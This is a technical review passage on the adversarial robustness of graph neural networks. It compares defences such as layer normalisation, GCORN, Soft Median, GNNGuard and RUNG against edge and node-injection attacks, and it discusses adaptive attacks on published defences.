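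The clean accuracies have a standard deviation of zero, which suggests that each row comes from a single trained network. If so, the reported variation reflects only repeated attacks, and retraining might shift any of these figures by about a point. A shift of that size could change the conclusion about normalisation but is unlikely to change the one about adversarial training.

It is less clear how the adversarially trained GAT resists injected nodes. It may have learned to discount injected neighbours, or to rely less on all neighbours, as the GPRGNN did when Gosch and colleagues trained it against edge attacks without a limit per node. All seven of GRB's basic networks use the edges, so none can serve as an edge-blind comparison. Accuracy rises with degree about as much after adversarial training (from 59.67% to 75.85%) as before it (from 59.88% to 75.76%), which suggests that the GAT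 still uses neighbours. But papers with many citation links may be easier to classify from their text alone.

### The other four graphs

The result for the GAT on grb-aminer does not hold in general. Zheng and colleagues publish detailed figures for only the ten highest-ranked networks on each graph, so the undefended version of a network is often missing. The ranking score is a weighted average of a network's accuracies on the clean graph and under the five attacks, with the $i$-th lowest accuracy weighted in proportion to $1/i^2$. The lowest accuracy therefore has 67% of the weight.

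The next table gives the most useful comparisons within one network. Each cell shows clean accuracy, then the lowest accuracy under any of the five attacks, both over all test nodes. GIN adds up the vectors of a node's neighbours instead of averaging them, and TAGCN uses learned weights to combine information from several distances within one layer. RobustGCN is itself a defence and represents each node by a mean and a variance. The graphs grb-flickr and grb-reddit come from social media, and the other two are small citation networks.

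| Graph | Network | No addition | Layer normalisation | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grb-cora | RobustGCN | 84.83 / 74.58 | – | 86.07 / 84.43 |
| grb-cora | GIN | – | 77.24 / 64.75 | 74.88 / 63.05 |
| grb-citeseer | RobustGCN | 73.16 / 54.90 | – | 75.03 / 71.30 |
| grb-citeseer | GIN | – | 66.04 / 52.16 | 67.82 / 44.71 |
| grb-flickr | GraphSAGE | 50.79 / 43.32 | 47.47 / 47.13 | 50.52 / 43.09 |
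| grb-reddit | TAGCN | 95.39 / 91.77 | 96.37 / 95.89 | 96.77 / 93.12 |
| grb-reddit | GraphSAGE | 95.16 / 85.98 | – | 90.48 / 90.16 |

On the two small citation graphs, adversarial training raises RobustGCN's lowest accuracy by 10 and 16 points, and its clean accuracy by one or two. It is less successful with GIN, whose lowest accuracy on both graphs is higher with layer normalisation than with adversarial training. However, the 44.71% on grb-citeseer has a standard deviation of nearly 10 points.

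On grb-flickr, adversarial training does not improve GraphSAGE's lowest accuracy under attack. The most damaging attacks are FGSM and PGD, even though FGSM was used in training. Layer normalisation raises accuracy under attack by 3.8 points but lowers it by 3.3 points on the clean graph.

On grb-reddit, normalisation helps TAGCN more than adversarial training does, and the difference is largest for low-degree nodes. On the lowest-degree third, TAGCN's accuracy under the TDGIA attack is 78.83% with no defence, 90.59% with normalisation and 70.17% with adversarial training, which therefore made the network more vulnerable. Under the same attack, adversarial training raised GraphSAGE's accuracy on these nodes from 71.00% to 86.29%, but it lowered clean accuracy over all test nodes by 4.7 points. The loss of clean accuracy can be close to zero or close to five points, depending on the network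 and the graph.

The adversarially trained GAT ranks first or second on the three citation graphs but is outside the top ten on grb-flickr and grb-reddit, where the normalised GAT ranks second and fourth, respectively. These two graphs have higher average degrees and different features, but it is hard to tell which difference matters with so few graphs.

All of these are transfer attacks from 2021 or earlier, and some transferred badly. TDGIA raised the ordinary GAT's accuracy on grb-flickr from 50.12% to 52.46%. Normalisation gave much less protection where the target more closely resembled the surrogate. On grb-cora, SPEIT reduced a normalised GCN's accuracy from 83.58% to 59.45%, and accuracy under attack was 48.06% on the lowest-degree third of nodes.

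An adaptive attacker would compute gradients through the defended network. Layer normalisation is differentiable, so it does not prevent this, and the attacker would use the gradients to change the direction of the injected vectors instead of their size. The attacker could also look for injected features that were absent from adversarial training. Some later injection attacks also preserve homophily by keeping the new nodes similar to their targets. The GRB figures are therefore upper bounds on what these defences would achieve against an attacker who knows about them.

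### Limiting how much a layer can magnify a change

Normalisation controls the size of the vectors that enter a layer. Another approach limits how much the layer can magnify the difference between two inputs. In *Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues (2024) do this with GCORN, a GCN whose weight matrices stay close to orthonormal.

Suppose an attacker changes the features $X$ by $\Delta$. Before the non-linearity, one layer's output changes by $\hat A\Delta W$, and

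$$\|\hat A\Delta W\|_F\le\|\hat A\|_2\,\|\Delta\|_F\,\|W\|_2.$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries, and $\|\cdot\|_2$ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. With the GCN's usual normalisation, $\|\hat A\|_2=1$. The function $\max(0,\cdot)$ cannot enlarge a difference, so a feature change $\Delta$ changes the output of two layers by at most $\|W^{(0)}\|_2\|W^{(1)}\|_2\|\Delta\|_F$. If both weight matrices can stretch a vector fivefold, a feature change could grow 25-fold. If their columns are orthonormal, meaning that $W^\top W=I$, both norms are 1 and the change cannot grow.

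Small weights alone would not make a network robust. Dividing both matrices by 10 divides the effect of any feature change by 100, but it also divides every class score by 100, so without bias terms all predictions stay the same. An orthonormal matrix limits the largest stretch and also prevents the layer from stretching some directions much more than others.

During training, GCORN replaces each $W$ in the forward pass by an approximately orthonormal matrix. It first divides $W$ by a scaling factor so that the procedure converges, then applies the following update a few times:

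$$\hat W_{k+1}=\hat W_k\Big(I+\tfrac12\big(I-\hat W_k^\top\hat W_k\big)\Big).$$

Each singular value $\sigma$ of the matrix then becomes $\sigma\big(1+\tfrac12(1-\sigma^2)\big)$. A value of 0.8 becomes 0.944 after one update and 0.995 after two. Higher-order versions of the formula add more terms and converge faster. The computation required depends on the width of the layers, not the size of the graph. Training took 4.8 seconds instead of 2.8 on Cora, and 78.4 instead of 77.8 on a reduced ogbn-arxiv with 31,971 nodes.

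Abbahaddou and colleagues' own theorem is about expected robustness, which they measure by how often random perturbations within a given distance change the output by more than a threshold. They argue that a network with good expected robustness is also robust in the worst case, but this doesn't follow, because harmful perturbations can be rare among random ones and still be easy to find with a gradient. The inequality above is more useful against an attacker because it holds for every feature change.

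GCORN was tested with a white-box PGD attack on the features, which is a more demanding test than GRB's transfer attacks. The comparison included Parseval regularisation, an older method that penalises weight matrices for departing from orthonormality.

| Accuracy under feature PGD | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed | ogbn-arxiv (reduced) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 54.1 | 52.3 | 66.1 | 67.5 |
| Parseval regularisation | 68.6 | 62.1 | 68.9 | 67.6 |
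| GCORN | 71.1 | 65.6 | 72.3 | 68.1 |

On Cora, GCORN gains 17.0 points over the GCN and Parseval regularisation gains 14.5, so most of the benefit comes from near-orthonormal weights rather than from GCORN's way of producing them. On ogbn-arxiv the attack did little damage, and the differences are within the variation between runs. The PGD attack may also have been fairly mild, since random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 reduced the GCN's accuracy on Cora more than PGD did, to 41.7%, and GCORN's to 57.6%.

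GCORN's robustness to feature changes did not measurably reduce its clean accuracy on Cora. The GCN scored 79.2%, and GCORN scored 78.8%, 79.8% and 80.8% with the first-, second- and third-order formulas, with standard deviations of about one point. The third-order version took more than twice as long to train as the first-order one. On three graph classification datasets, clean accuracy changed by less than a point in either direction.

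Abbahaddou and colleagues also tested GCORN against three attacks that changed 10% of the edges. GCORN was the most accurate of seven networks in 8 of 12 combinations of attack and graph. Under Metattack, it raised the GCN's accuracy from 73.0% to 77.3% on Cora and from 63.2% to 73.7% on Citeseer. On Pubmed it reached only 71.8%, compared with 84.8% for GNNGuard, which gives less weight to dissimilar neighbours. The feature bound does not explain these gains. The separate bound for edge changes applies to a probability, but it contains the norm of the whole feature matrix, which tends to grow with the graph, so the bound can easily exceed 1 and then guarantees nothing.

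Abbahaddou's doctoral thesis, *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2025), presents a second defence, RobustCRF, alongside GCORN. RobustCRF leaves the trained network unchanged and adjusts its outputs at prediction time, on the assumption that graphs close to the input should receive similar predictions.

GCORN and layer normalisation have different weaknesses. GCORN does not limit the size of an injected node's features, so in the earlier example the node at −8 would still move the average of five neighbours at 1.0 to −0.5. Normalisation prevents that, but it can magnify small feature changes because it divides by the standard deviation. For example, it turns (0.10, 0.11, 0.09) into (0, 1.22, −1.22). Moving two of the original entries by 0.02 gives (0.10, 0.09, 0.11), which becomes (0, −1.22, 1.22). Using both defences would limit the size of injected vectors and the stretch within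 each layer, but an injected vector of ordinary size would still enter the average with the same weight as a genuine one.

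## Aggregation that resists outlying neighbours

A network can limit the effect of outlying neighbours by replacing the average with a rule that gives them little or no weight. Statisticians have studied such rules since the 1960s, and the best known is the median. It protects well against a minority of false neighbours, but on a clean graph it discards information that an average keeps.

### The breakdown point

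The breakdown point of a rule is the smallest share of its inputs that an attacker must control in order to move the result arbitrarily far. For a rule $t$ and a set $X$ of $n$ inputs, it is

$$\epsilon^*(t,X)=\min_{1\le m\le n}\Big\{\frac mn:\ \sup_{X'}\|t(X)-t(X')\|=\infty\Big\},$$

where $X'$ is any version of $X$ with at most $m$ inputs changed. One changed value can drag a mean anywhere, so the mean's breakdown point is $1/n$, which approaches zero as $n$ grows. To do the same to a median, the attacker needs $\lfloor (n+1)/2\rfloor$ of the values, so a median withstands any share below half. Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation*, cite a proof that no rule can do better if its result shifts and rotates along with its inputs.

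In the earlier example of five neighbours near 1.0 and one injected node at −8, the mean fell to −0.5, but the median is still 1.0. Three more injected nodes at −8 would only lower the median to 0.9. With a fifth injected node, there are as many injected neighbours as genuine ones, and the median drops to −3.55.

Median aggregation can reduce clean accuracy when a minority of genuine neighbours helps identify a node's class. Suppose nodes of one class typically have neighbours with the values (0, 0, 0, 1, 1), and nodes of another class have neighbours with the values (0, 0, 0, 0, 0). The means are 0.4 and 0, so a classifier can separate the classes. Both medians are 0, and no later layer can recover the difference. Two false neighbours could also have the value 1, so a rule that ignores every minority of false neighbours must ignore these two genuine ones as well.

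If the features are word lists, a median of the raw lists would be almost entirely zeros, because most words occur in only a few of a node's neighbours. Graph neural networks avoid the worst of this loss by multiplying the features by a weight matrix before aggregating them, which mixes many words into each entry.

### Soft Medoid

A median requires values in order, and vectors have no natural order. Geisler and colleagues therefore start from the medoid, the input whose summed distance to all the others is smallest. But the medoid is a single neighbour's vector, so it discards the rest, and during training the gradient reaches only that neighbour. Their Soft Medoid replaces the choice of one neighbour with weights:

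$$t(X)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i x_i,\qquad s_i=\frac{\exp\big(-\frac1T\sum_j\|x_j-x_i\|\big)}{\sum_q\exp\big(-\frac1T\sum_j\|x_j-x_q\|\big)}.$$

The closer a neighbour is to most of the others, the larger its weight. The temperature $T$ sets how sharply the weights fall with distance. The result approaches the medoid as $T$ goes to zero, and the mean as $T$ grows without limit.

In the example, the summed distance is 9.2 for a neighbour at 1.0 and 45 for the injected node. At $T=1$, the injected node's weight is practically zero and the result is 0.997. The result falls to 0.95 at $T=10$ and −0.11 at $T=100$, while an ordinary mean gives −0.5.

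Geisler and colleagues prove that the breakdown point is one half at every finite temperature. A distant neighbour's weight shrinks exponentially with its distance, while its value grows only linearly, so their product tends to zero. At $T=100$, moving the injected node from −8 to −80 makes it less harmful, and the result rises to 0.37. The most harmful position is around −25, which lowers the result to −0.72. The guarantee rules out unlimited damage, but a single neighbour can still flip the prediction because a classifier can go wrong after a small shift.

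In a GCN, each neighbour has a weight $a_j$ that depends on node degrees. The weighted version multiplies the distances by $a_j$, replaces $s_i$ with $s_i a_i$, and rescales the result so that the total weight is unchanged. At infinite temperature, this is an ordinary GCN layer. The guarantee now holds only if the false neighbours carry less than half of the total weight, however many there are. This favours the attacker, because a GCN gives extra weight to injected nodes with few edges.

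### The diffusion step

Any such rule needs enough neighbours to form a majority. Geisler and colleagues supply them with graph diffusion convolution (GDC), which replaces the adjacency matrix with the personalised PageRank matrix

$$\Pi=\alpha\big(I-(1-\alpha)D^{-1}A\big)^{-1},$$

where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of degrees. Consider a random walk that starts at node $u$ and stops with probability $\alpha$ before each step. $\Pi_{uv}$ is the probability that it stops at $v$. With $\alpha=0.15$, the walk often ends several links away, so a node with two neighbours receives weighted messages from many more nodes. On Cora-ML, the Soft Medoid uses the 64 with the largest weights.

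However, a false edge also lets the diffusion walk reach the false neighbour's own neighbours. Diffusion therefore increases the number of false messages as well as genuine ones, and the added messages are not independent evidence.

The next table gives results on Cora-ML for networks that all use diffusion. The last column is the average number of added edges that a randomised smoothing vote provably withstands, among correctly classified nodes. The same voting method provided the certificates for adversarially trained networks.

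| Aggregation | Clean accuracy (%) | Added edges withstood |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.5 | 0.25 |
| Soft Medoid, $T=1$ | 82.3 | 0.66 |
| Soft Medoid, $T=0.5$ | 79.5 | 0.79 |
| Soft Medoid, $T=0.2$ | 77.0 | 0.89 |
| Medoid | 72.4 | 0.73 |
| Median of each entry | 80.1 | 0.41 |

Most of the gain in robustness comes with the first 1.2-point drop in clean accuracy. Lowering the temperature to 0.2 reduces clean accuracy by another 5.3 points for a much smaller gain. Below 0.2, robustness falls, probably because the rule then ignores all but one neighbour. The medoid itself loses 11.1 points of clean accuracy and is less robust than the best soft version. The loss of accuracy is smaller on Citeseer, where a GCN has 71.0% clean accuracy and withstands 0.16 added edges, while the Soft Medoid with $T=0.2$ has 70.2% and withstands 0.89.

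Diffusion alone does not explain the improvement, since a GCN without it also withstands 0.25 edges. The Soft Medoid's effect without diffusion is harder to judge, because the published comparison uses $T=50$, where the rule is close to an average. Geisler and colleagues found that the networks became more robust to changed edges but less robust to changed features, though they also give a setting that improves robustness to features.

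### Soft Median

The Soft Medoid computes the distance between every pair of neighbours, which takes too much memory on large graphs. In 2021, Geisler and colleagues introduced the Soft Median, which needs one distance per neighbour. It first takes the median of each entry separately, giving a central vector $\bar x$, and then computes

$$t(X)=\sum_i s_i x_i,\qquad s_i\propto\exp\Big(-\frac{\|\bar x-x_i\|}{T\sqrt d}\Big),$$

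where $d$ is the number of entries per vector. Its limits are similar. It approaches the mean at high temperatures and the neighbour nearest to $\bar x$ at low ones, and its breakdown point is one half. Its temperatures are not comparable with those of the Soft Medoid, which adds up the distances to all neighbours. In the example, $T=10$ gives 0.95 with the Soft Medoid but 0.32 with the Soft Median.

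Geisler and colleagues combined the Soft Median with the same diffusion step and tested it on Cora-ML with a PR-BCD attack on 10% of the edges, computed against an undefended GCN. With diffusion and ordinary aggregation, the network had 84.2% clean accuracy and 67.4% under attack. Switching to the Soft Median lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 points, to 82.4%, and raised accuracy under attack by 7.8 points, to 75.2%. The Soft Medoid performed similarly, at 81.9% and 76.1%.

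Geisler and colleagues measured how far an attack on 25% of the edges moved the hidden representations, and found that the Soft Median reduced this error by only about 20%. The theory might suggest a larger reduction, but they point out that an optimal breakdown point does not prove adversarial robustness.

The Soft Median scales well. It ran on a citation graph of 111 million nodes as part of PPRGo, a network that aggregates once over the nodes with the highest PageRank weights. An attacker who could change a number of edges equal to a quarter of the target node's succeeded about 90% of the time against ordinary PPRGo and about 30% against the version with the Soft Median.

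### Weights from similarity and from variance

A median compares neighbours with one another. Zhang and Zitnik (2020), in *GNNGuard*, instead compare each neighbour with the node that receives the message, because damaging attacks tend to link dissimilar nodes. GNNGuard computes the cosine similarity $s_{uv}$ of the two nodes' representations in every layer, then sets the weight of neighbour $v$ to

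$$\alpha_{uv}=\frac{N}{N+1}\cdot\frac{s_{uv}}{\sum_{w}s_{uw}},$$

where $N$ is the number of neighbours with non-zero similarity. The node's own vector gets weight $1/(N+1)$. If four neighbours have similarities 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1, their weights are 0.256, 0.256, 0.256 and 0.032, compared with 0.2 each under equal weighting.

GNNGuard then removes some edges entirely. A small learned function takes the weights in both directions, $\alpha_{uv}$ and $\alpha_{vu}$, and GNNGuard drops the edge if the output is below a threshold. To prevent the graph from changing abruptly between layers, it mixes the new weights with those of the previous layer. On ogbn-arxiv under a poisoning attack by Nettack, a GCN had 23.5% accuracy without GNNGuard and 42.5% with it. Accuracy with GNNGuard was 35.0% without edge removal and 40.5% without mixing, so removal contributes more than mixing.

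On Cora, where Nettack could change as many edges as each target had, GNNGuard raised a GCN's accuracy from 25.0% to 70.5%. These figures cover 40 selected targets that the original network classified correctly, and are not comparable with the paper's clean accuracies. On Citeseer, a GAT with GNNGuard scored 76.5% under attack, while an ordinary GAT scored 71.8% on the clean graph. Nettack was not adapted to GNNGuard, which matters a great deal for defences based on similarity.

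*Robust Graph Convolutional Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) introduces RobustGCN, which represents each node in the hidden layers as a Gaussian distribution, with a mean and a variance, instead of a single vector. The aggregation gives less weight to neighbours with high variance. Zhu and colleagues reason that attackers make unusual changes, such as adding links between different communities, and that the variances can absorb the effect of these changes.

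This argument has a gap, because the variance of a weighted sum of independent Gaussians does not depend on how much their means disagree. If the Gaussians have means $\mu_j$ and variances $v_j$, the sum has mean $\sum_j w_j\mu_j$ and variance $\sum_j w_j^2v_j$. A false neighbour with a very different mean but a small variance would therefore shift the mean while adding little to the variance. In Zhang and Zitnik's test on Cora, RobustGCN had 21.5% accuracy under the direct attack, slightly worse than the undefended GCN. It helped more when the attacker could only change edges around the target's neighbours, with 60.5% accuracy compared with 52.5% for an undefended GIN.

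### Why a median drifts

A median holds up until the false neighbours reach half, but it can become inaccurate well before that. Hou, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation*, explain this through the quantities that means and medians minimise. For inputs $x_j$ on a line,

$$\text{mean}=\arg\min_z\sum_j(z-x_j)^2,\qquad \text{median}=\arg\min_z\sum_j|z-x_j|.$$

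Minimising the sum of squared distances gives each input influence in proportion to its distance from the result. Minimising the sum of absolute distances, known as ℓ1 estimation, gives all inputs equal influence. An input at −8 then has no more influence than one at 0, but it still affects the result, however distant it is.

Suppose the genuine neighbours have values 0.2, 0.6, 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8, with a median of 1.0. One injected node at −8 lowers the median to 0.8, a second lowers it to 0.6, a third to 0.4 and a fourth to 0.2. The earlier example did not show this drift, because its genuine neighbours were nearly identical.

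Hou and colleagues argue that the Soft Median and two other defences, TWIRLS and ElasticGNN, all approximate ℓ1 estimation, which would explain why their accuracies under adaptive attacks are so similar. The Soft Median fits this description even though it gives a distant outlier hardly any weight, because it measures distance from the ordinary median, which the outliers have already moved. With four injected nodes in the example, that median is 0.2, so the Soft Median gives the most weight to the genuine neighbour at 0.2.

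In a simulation, Hou and colleagues drew genuine points around (0, 0) and outliers around (8, 8). As the outliers increased from 15% to 45% of the sample, the ℓ1 estimate moved further from the true centre.

### How RUNG stops counting distant neighbours

Their remedy is the minimax concave penalty (MCP), which replaces the distance $y$ with

$$\rho_\gamma(y)=\begin{cases}y-\dfrac{y^2}{2\gamma}&\text{if }y<\gamma,\\[4pt]\dfrac{\gamma}{2}&\text{if }y\ge\gamma.\end{cases}$$

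The strength of the pull is the slope of this function, which is $1-y/\gamma$ up to the threshold $\gamma$ and zero beyond it. With $\gamma=3$, a neighbour at distance 0.3 pulls with strength 0.9, one at distance 1.5 with strength 0.5, and one at distance 9 not at all, so more outliers beyond the threshold would not add to the total pull.

Hou and colleagues' network, RUNG (Robust Unbiased Aggregation), first runs an ordinary neural network on each node separately, as APPNP does, which gives a vector $f_i^{(0)}$. It then looks for vectors $f_i$ that minimise

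$$\sum_{(i,j)\in E}\rho_\gamma(y_{ij})+\lambda\sum_i\|f_i-f_i^{(0)}\|^2,\qquad y_{ij}=\Big\|\frac{f_i}{\sqrt{d_i}}-\frac{f_j}{\sqrt{d_j}}\Big\|,$$

where $E$ is the set of edges. The first sum draws linked nodes together, and the second keeps each node near the vector that its own features produced. The penalty is awkward to minimise directly, so RUNG repeats three steps.

1. Compute the difference $y_{ij}$ across every edge.
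2. Give each edge the weight $W_{ij}=\max\big(0,\tfrac{1}{2y_{ij}}-\tfrac{1}{2\gamma}\big)$. This replaces the penalty with a quadratic curve that touches it at the current $y_{ij}$ and lies on or above it elsewhere.
3. Update every node by a weighted average of its neighbours and its own starting vector:

$$f_i\leftarrow\frac{\sum_{j}W_{ij}\,f_j/\sqrt{d_id_j}+\lambda f_i^{(0)}}{\sum_jW_{ij}/d_i+\lambda}.$$

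Each repetition is one layer, and RUNG has ten layers. Hou and colleagues prove that no repetition can raise the quantity RUNG minimises, so users don't have to tune a step size. If every $W_{ij}$ is 1, the layer is the same as in APPNP. If $\gamma$ is infinite, RUNG becomes an ℓ1 version, which Hou and colleagues call RUNG-ℓ1 and use as a control.

Ignoring node degrees, suppose a node has a value of 0.8 and its two neighbours have values of 1.0 and −8. RUNG-ℓ1 gives the neighbours weights of 2.5 and 0.057. Their distances from the node are 0.2 and 8.8, so each exerts the same pull, 0.5, when weight is multiplied by distance. With $\gamma=3$, RUNG gives the first neighbour a weight of 2.33 and the second zero.

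The node's own features influence the result more in RUNG than in a median. When more than half of the points in the simulation were outliers, the MCP estimate settled on the outliers, as it had to without other information. RUNG's iteration starts from the node's own vector, and the second sum keeps the result near it, so RUNG can discard false neighbours even when they are the majority. The same mechanism could discard genuine neighbours of a node whose own features are misleading, and the graph is most useful for such nodes.

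The effectiveness of robust aggregation also depends on the backbone. In a GCN, a weight matrix transforms the vectors between aggregations, so a false edge that stands out in one layer may not stand out in the next. Under an attack on 20% of Cora's edges, Hou and colleagues' rule achieved 64.3% accuracy in a GCN and 71.8% in the APPNP-style version.

### RUNG under attack

The next table gives accuracies on Cora-ML under an adaptive PGD attack on all the test nodes at once. Each column heading is the share of edges the attacker may change.

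| Network | Clean | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edges | 65.0 | 65.0 | 65.0 | 65.0 | 65.0 |
| GCN | 85.0 | 75.3 | 69.6 | 60.9 | 48.4 |
| RobustGCN | 85.7 | 75.0 | 69.1 | 59.8 | 46.1 |
| GNNGuard | 83.1 | 74.6 | 70.2 | 63.1 | 51.0 |
| Soft Median | 85.0 | 78.6 | 75.5 | 69.5 | 58.1 |
| RUNG-ℓ1 | 85.8 | 78.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 | 59.8 |
| RUNG | 84.6 | 78.9 | 75.7 | 71.8 | 65.1 |
| RUNG, adversarial training | 84.3 | 81.8 | 79.9 | 77.3 | 69.1 |

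Comparing RUNG with RUNG-ℓ1 isolates the effect of the MCP penalty. The penalty lowers accuracy by 1.2 points on the clean graph but raises it by 0.5 points at a 5% attack budget, 3.7 at 20% and 5.3 at 40%. The gain grows with the budget, as expected from the argument about drift, because drift increases with the number of outliers. It also means that RUNG has little advantage over the Soft Median when the attack budget is small. On Citeseer, RUNG-ℓ1 is more accurate than RUNG when the attacker targets individual nodes with a small budget. At a 40% budget on Cora-ML, RUNG is no more accurate than a network that ignores the edges.

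Adding adversarial training to RUNG lowers clean accuracy from 84.6% to 84.3%, within the variation between runs, and raises accuracy at a 20% attack budget from 71.8% to 77.3%. Hou and colleagues' table doesn't include the dataset's name, but the figures for ordinary training match those for Cora-ML under this attack. Gosch and colleagues found that adversarial training gave almost no benefit to networks with a fixed filter. RUNG's edge weights depend on learned vectors, so training can push the vectors at the two ends of a likely false edge apart until the edge's weight falls to zero. But Hou and colleagues followed Xu and colleagues' training procedure and report no self-trained control, so part of the 5.5-point gain may have another cause.

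The difference between a median and RUNG is clearer in attacks on single nodes. On Cora-ML, when the attacker could change as many edges as the target had, the Soft Median classified 46.7% of the targets correctly and RUNG 70.7%. At one and a half times the target's degree, enough for false neighbours to outnumber genuine ones, the Soft Median fell to 8.0%, while RUNG stayed at 69.3%. The network without edges scored 72.6% on these targets, so RUNG nearly matched it under heavy attack and still had 84.0% clean accuracy. The standard deviations are around ten points, far smaller than the gap between the Soft Median and RUNG.

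On ogbn-arxiv, Hou and colleagues attacked with PR-BCD instead. With 10% of the edges changed, a GCN had 41.8% accuracy, the Soft Median 50.1% and RUNG 61.2%. RUNG's clean accuracy was 70.2%, compared with 71.9% for the GCN. RUNG's clean accuracy varied by about two points between runs, however.

Injected nodes did more damage. On Citeseer, an attack that followed the set-up of TDGIA reduced the accuracy of a GCN from 75.40% to 28.14%, the Soft Median from 74.82% to 38.91%, and RUNG from 75.65% to 51.13%. RUNG lost no clean accuracy relative to the GCN, but its accuracy under attack was far below the 67.7% that a network that ignores edges achieves on Citeseer in the other tests. The attacker could inject 100 nodes with a degree limit of 200. If the limit applied to each node, that allowed up to 20,000 new edges in a graph with fewer than 5,000. The attacker can also give an injected node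 features similar enough to the target's to stay within $\gamma$, whereas an attacker who only adds edges has to find such a node in the graph.

The small loss of clean accuracy is partly a result of selection, because Hou and colleagues chose the most robust settings among those that lost less than about one point. A smaller $\gamma$ removes more edges and makes the model more robust to large attacks, but it lowers clean accuracy further.

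Zero weights also make a gradient attack a less informative test of robustness. If the endpoints of a possible edge differ by more than $\gamma$, slightly raising the probability of that edge affects the output only through the degrees, so PGD is unlikely to choose it. But adding many edges at once raises the degrees, shrinks the vectors $f_i/\sqrt{d_i}$ and can bring the differences back below $\gamma$. In the example with values 0.8 and −8, the difference is only 0.88 if both nodes have degree 100, and RUNG would keep the edge. An attack that searched for such combinations might do better than PGD.

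### Few neighbours, and neighbours of other classes

A median gives little protection to nodes with one or two neighbours. The median of two values is their mean, so a genuine neighbour at 1.0 and a false one at −8 give −3.5 whether the rule is the mean or the median. The soft versions do no better. Two equally weighted inputs have the same summed distance and lie equally far from their midpoint, so both soft rules give each input half the weight at any positive temperature. Including the node's own vector helps slightly, but for a node with one genuine neighbour, two false edges are then enough to match the number of genuine inputs.

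Geisler and colleagues use diffusion to protect low-degree nodes. They report that combining it with the Soft Medoid made these nodes up to eight times as robust as in a GCN, as measured by robustness certificates. A false edge is still a large share of such a node's links, so much of the diffused weight comes through it.

GNNGuard does not need a majority, but its normalisation creates a similar problem. If a node has a single neighbour, the formula gives that neighbour a weight of ½ however small the similarity is, because $s_{uv}$ cancels. Only the removal step can then exclude it. RUNG's weights avoid this because they depend on the actual difference. But once RUNG has removed a node's few edges, it can classify the node only by the node's own features.

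On heterophilic graphs, GNNGuard and RUNG would remove many genuine edges because they treat a large difference between linked nodes as a sign of attack. A median can still work if nearly all neighbours of nodes in one class belong to one other class, because that class forms the majority. It fails when the mixture of neighbours identifies the class, as in the example with two ones among five values.

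There is little experimental evidence on how robust aggregation performs on heterophilic graphs. Hou and colleagues concentrated on homophilic graphs and left heterophilic ones for future work. Zhang and Zitnik tested GNNGuard on synthetic heterophilic graphs of 1,000 nodes, where a node's label was its structural role, such as its position in a small house-shaped pattern. GNNGuard raised a GCN's accuracy under attack from 38.5% to 71.5%. For this test, however, they compared nodes using 73 counts that describe the pattern of links around each node, instead of using node features. These counts describe the same structural roles that define the labels, and a real heterophilic graph may not have a measure so closely related to its labels.

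## Attacks designed against the defence

Zhang and Zitnik tested GNNGuard against an attack that was not designed to defeat it. Most published figures for defences come from tests of this kind, and such figures can overstate robustness considerably.

Suppose an attacker may add ten edges, and eight of the ten most harmful to a GCN join nodes with a cosine similarity below 0.1. A defence that deletes edges below this threshold leaves only two of them. An attacker who knows the rule can instead choose ten edges above the threshold. Even if each does half as much damage as one of the original ten, together they do two and a half times as much damage as the two that survived.

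### Gradients through the defence

An adaptive attacker wants the gradient of the loss with respect to every possible edge, computed through the whole defended network. Many defences let the attacker compute it directly because all their parts are differentiable. However, a gradient search misses edges that are removed by a threshold, as in GNNGuard, or given zero weight, as in RUNG.

The usual remedy is to replace the awkward component with a smooth substitute while searching for an attack, then test the original defence on the resulting graph. A bad substitute leads to a weak attack, but it cannot make the defence look worse than it is, because the final test uses the original defence.

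Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues attacked seven defences in this way in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023). Before running any experiments, they sorted 49 published methods into categories and chose the seven, most of which were highly cited. Three are GNNGuard, RobustGCN and the Soft Median with diffusion. The other four work as follows.

- Jaccard-GCN deletes edges between nodes whose word lists overlap too little.
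- SVD-GCN replaces the adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation, because Nettack's changes mostly affect the part that the approximation discards.
- ProGNN learns a corrected adjacency matrix together with the network's weights.
- GRAND trains on several copies of the graph, each with some nodes' features set to zero, and penalises differences between its predictions for the copies.

Each defence needed its own adjustments.

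| Defence | Difficulty for the attacker | Adjustment during the search |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | Deletes edges between dissimilar nodes | Consider only edges that it would keep |
| GNNGuard | Threshold blocks gradients; divides by tiny numbers | Move the threshold so that gradients get through; use a larger stabilising constant |
| Soft Median | Measures distances only to existing neighbours | Measure distances to all nodes |
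| RobustGCN | Unstable gradients through training | Use a larger stabilising constant |
| GRAND | Random deletions make gradients noisy | Reuse one random seed; start from a graph that harmed ProGNN |
| ProGNN | Attack works for only one random seed | Attack several separately trained copies |
| SVD-GCN | Unstable gradients of the approximation | Replace the approximation with a weighted sum |

The substitute for SVD-GCN took the most thought. Let $v_1,\dots,v_r$ be the eigenvectors that the approximation keeps, and let $P=\sum_k v_kv_k^\top$ be the projection onto them. A new edge between nodes $i$ and $j$ changes row $i$ of the matrix at position $j$ and row $j$ at position $i$. The diagonal entries of $P$ measure how much of each change survives the projection, so Mujkanovic and colleagues give the edge the weight

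$$W_{ij}=\tfrac12(P_{ii}+P_{jj})$$

and approximate the defended matrix by $\mathrm{LRA}(A)+\Delta_A\circ W$. Here $\mathrm{LRA}$ is the low-rank approximation, $\Delta_A$ is the attacker's change, and $\circ$ multiplies matching entries. An edge whose endpoints have diagonal entries 0.9 and 0.7 keeps 80% of its strength, while one with 0.05 and 0.03 keeps 4%. An ordinary attack wastes much of its budget on edges of the second kind.

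With this substitute, attacks evaluated over the whole test set cut SVD-GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML to 24% by poisoning 2.5% of the edges, and to 9% by changing 5% after training. In Hou and colleagues' experiments, a network that ignores edges had 65% accuracy on the same dataset. The most effective changes connected nodes to high-degree nodes. A first working attack took half an hour for Jaccard-GCN and three days for SVD-GCN.

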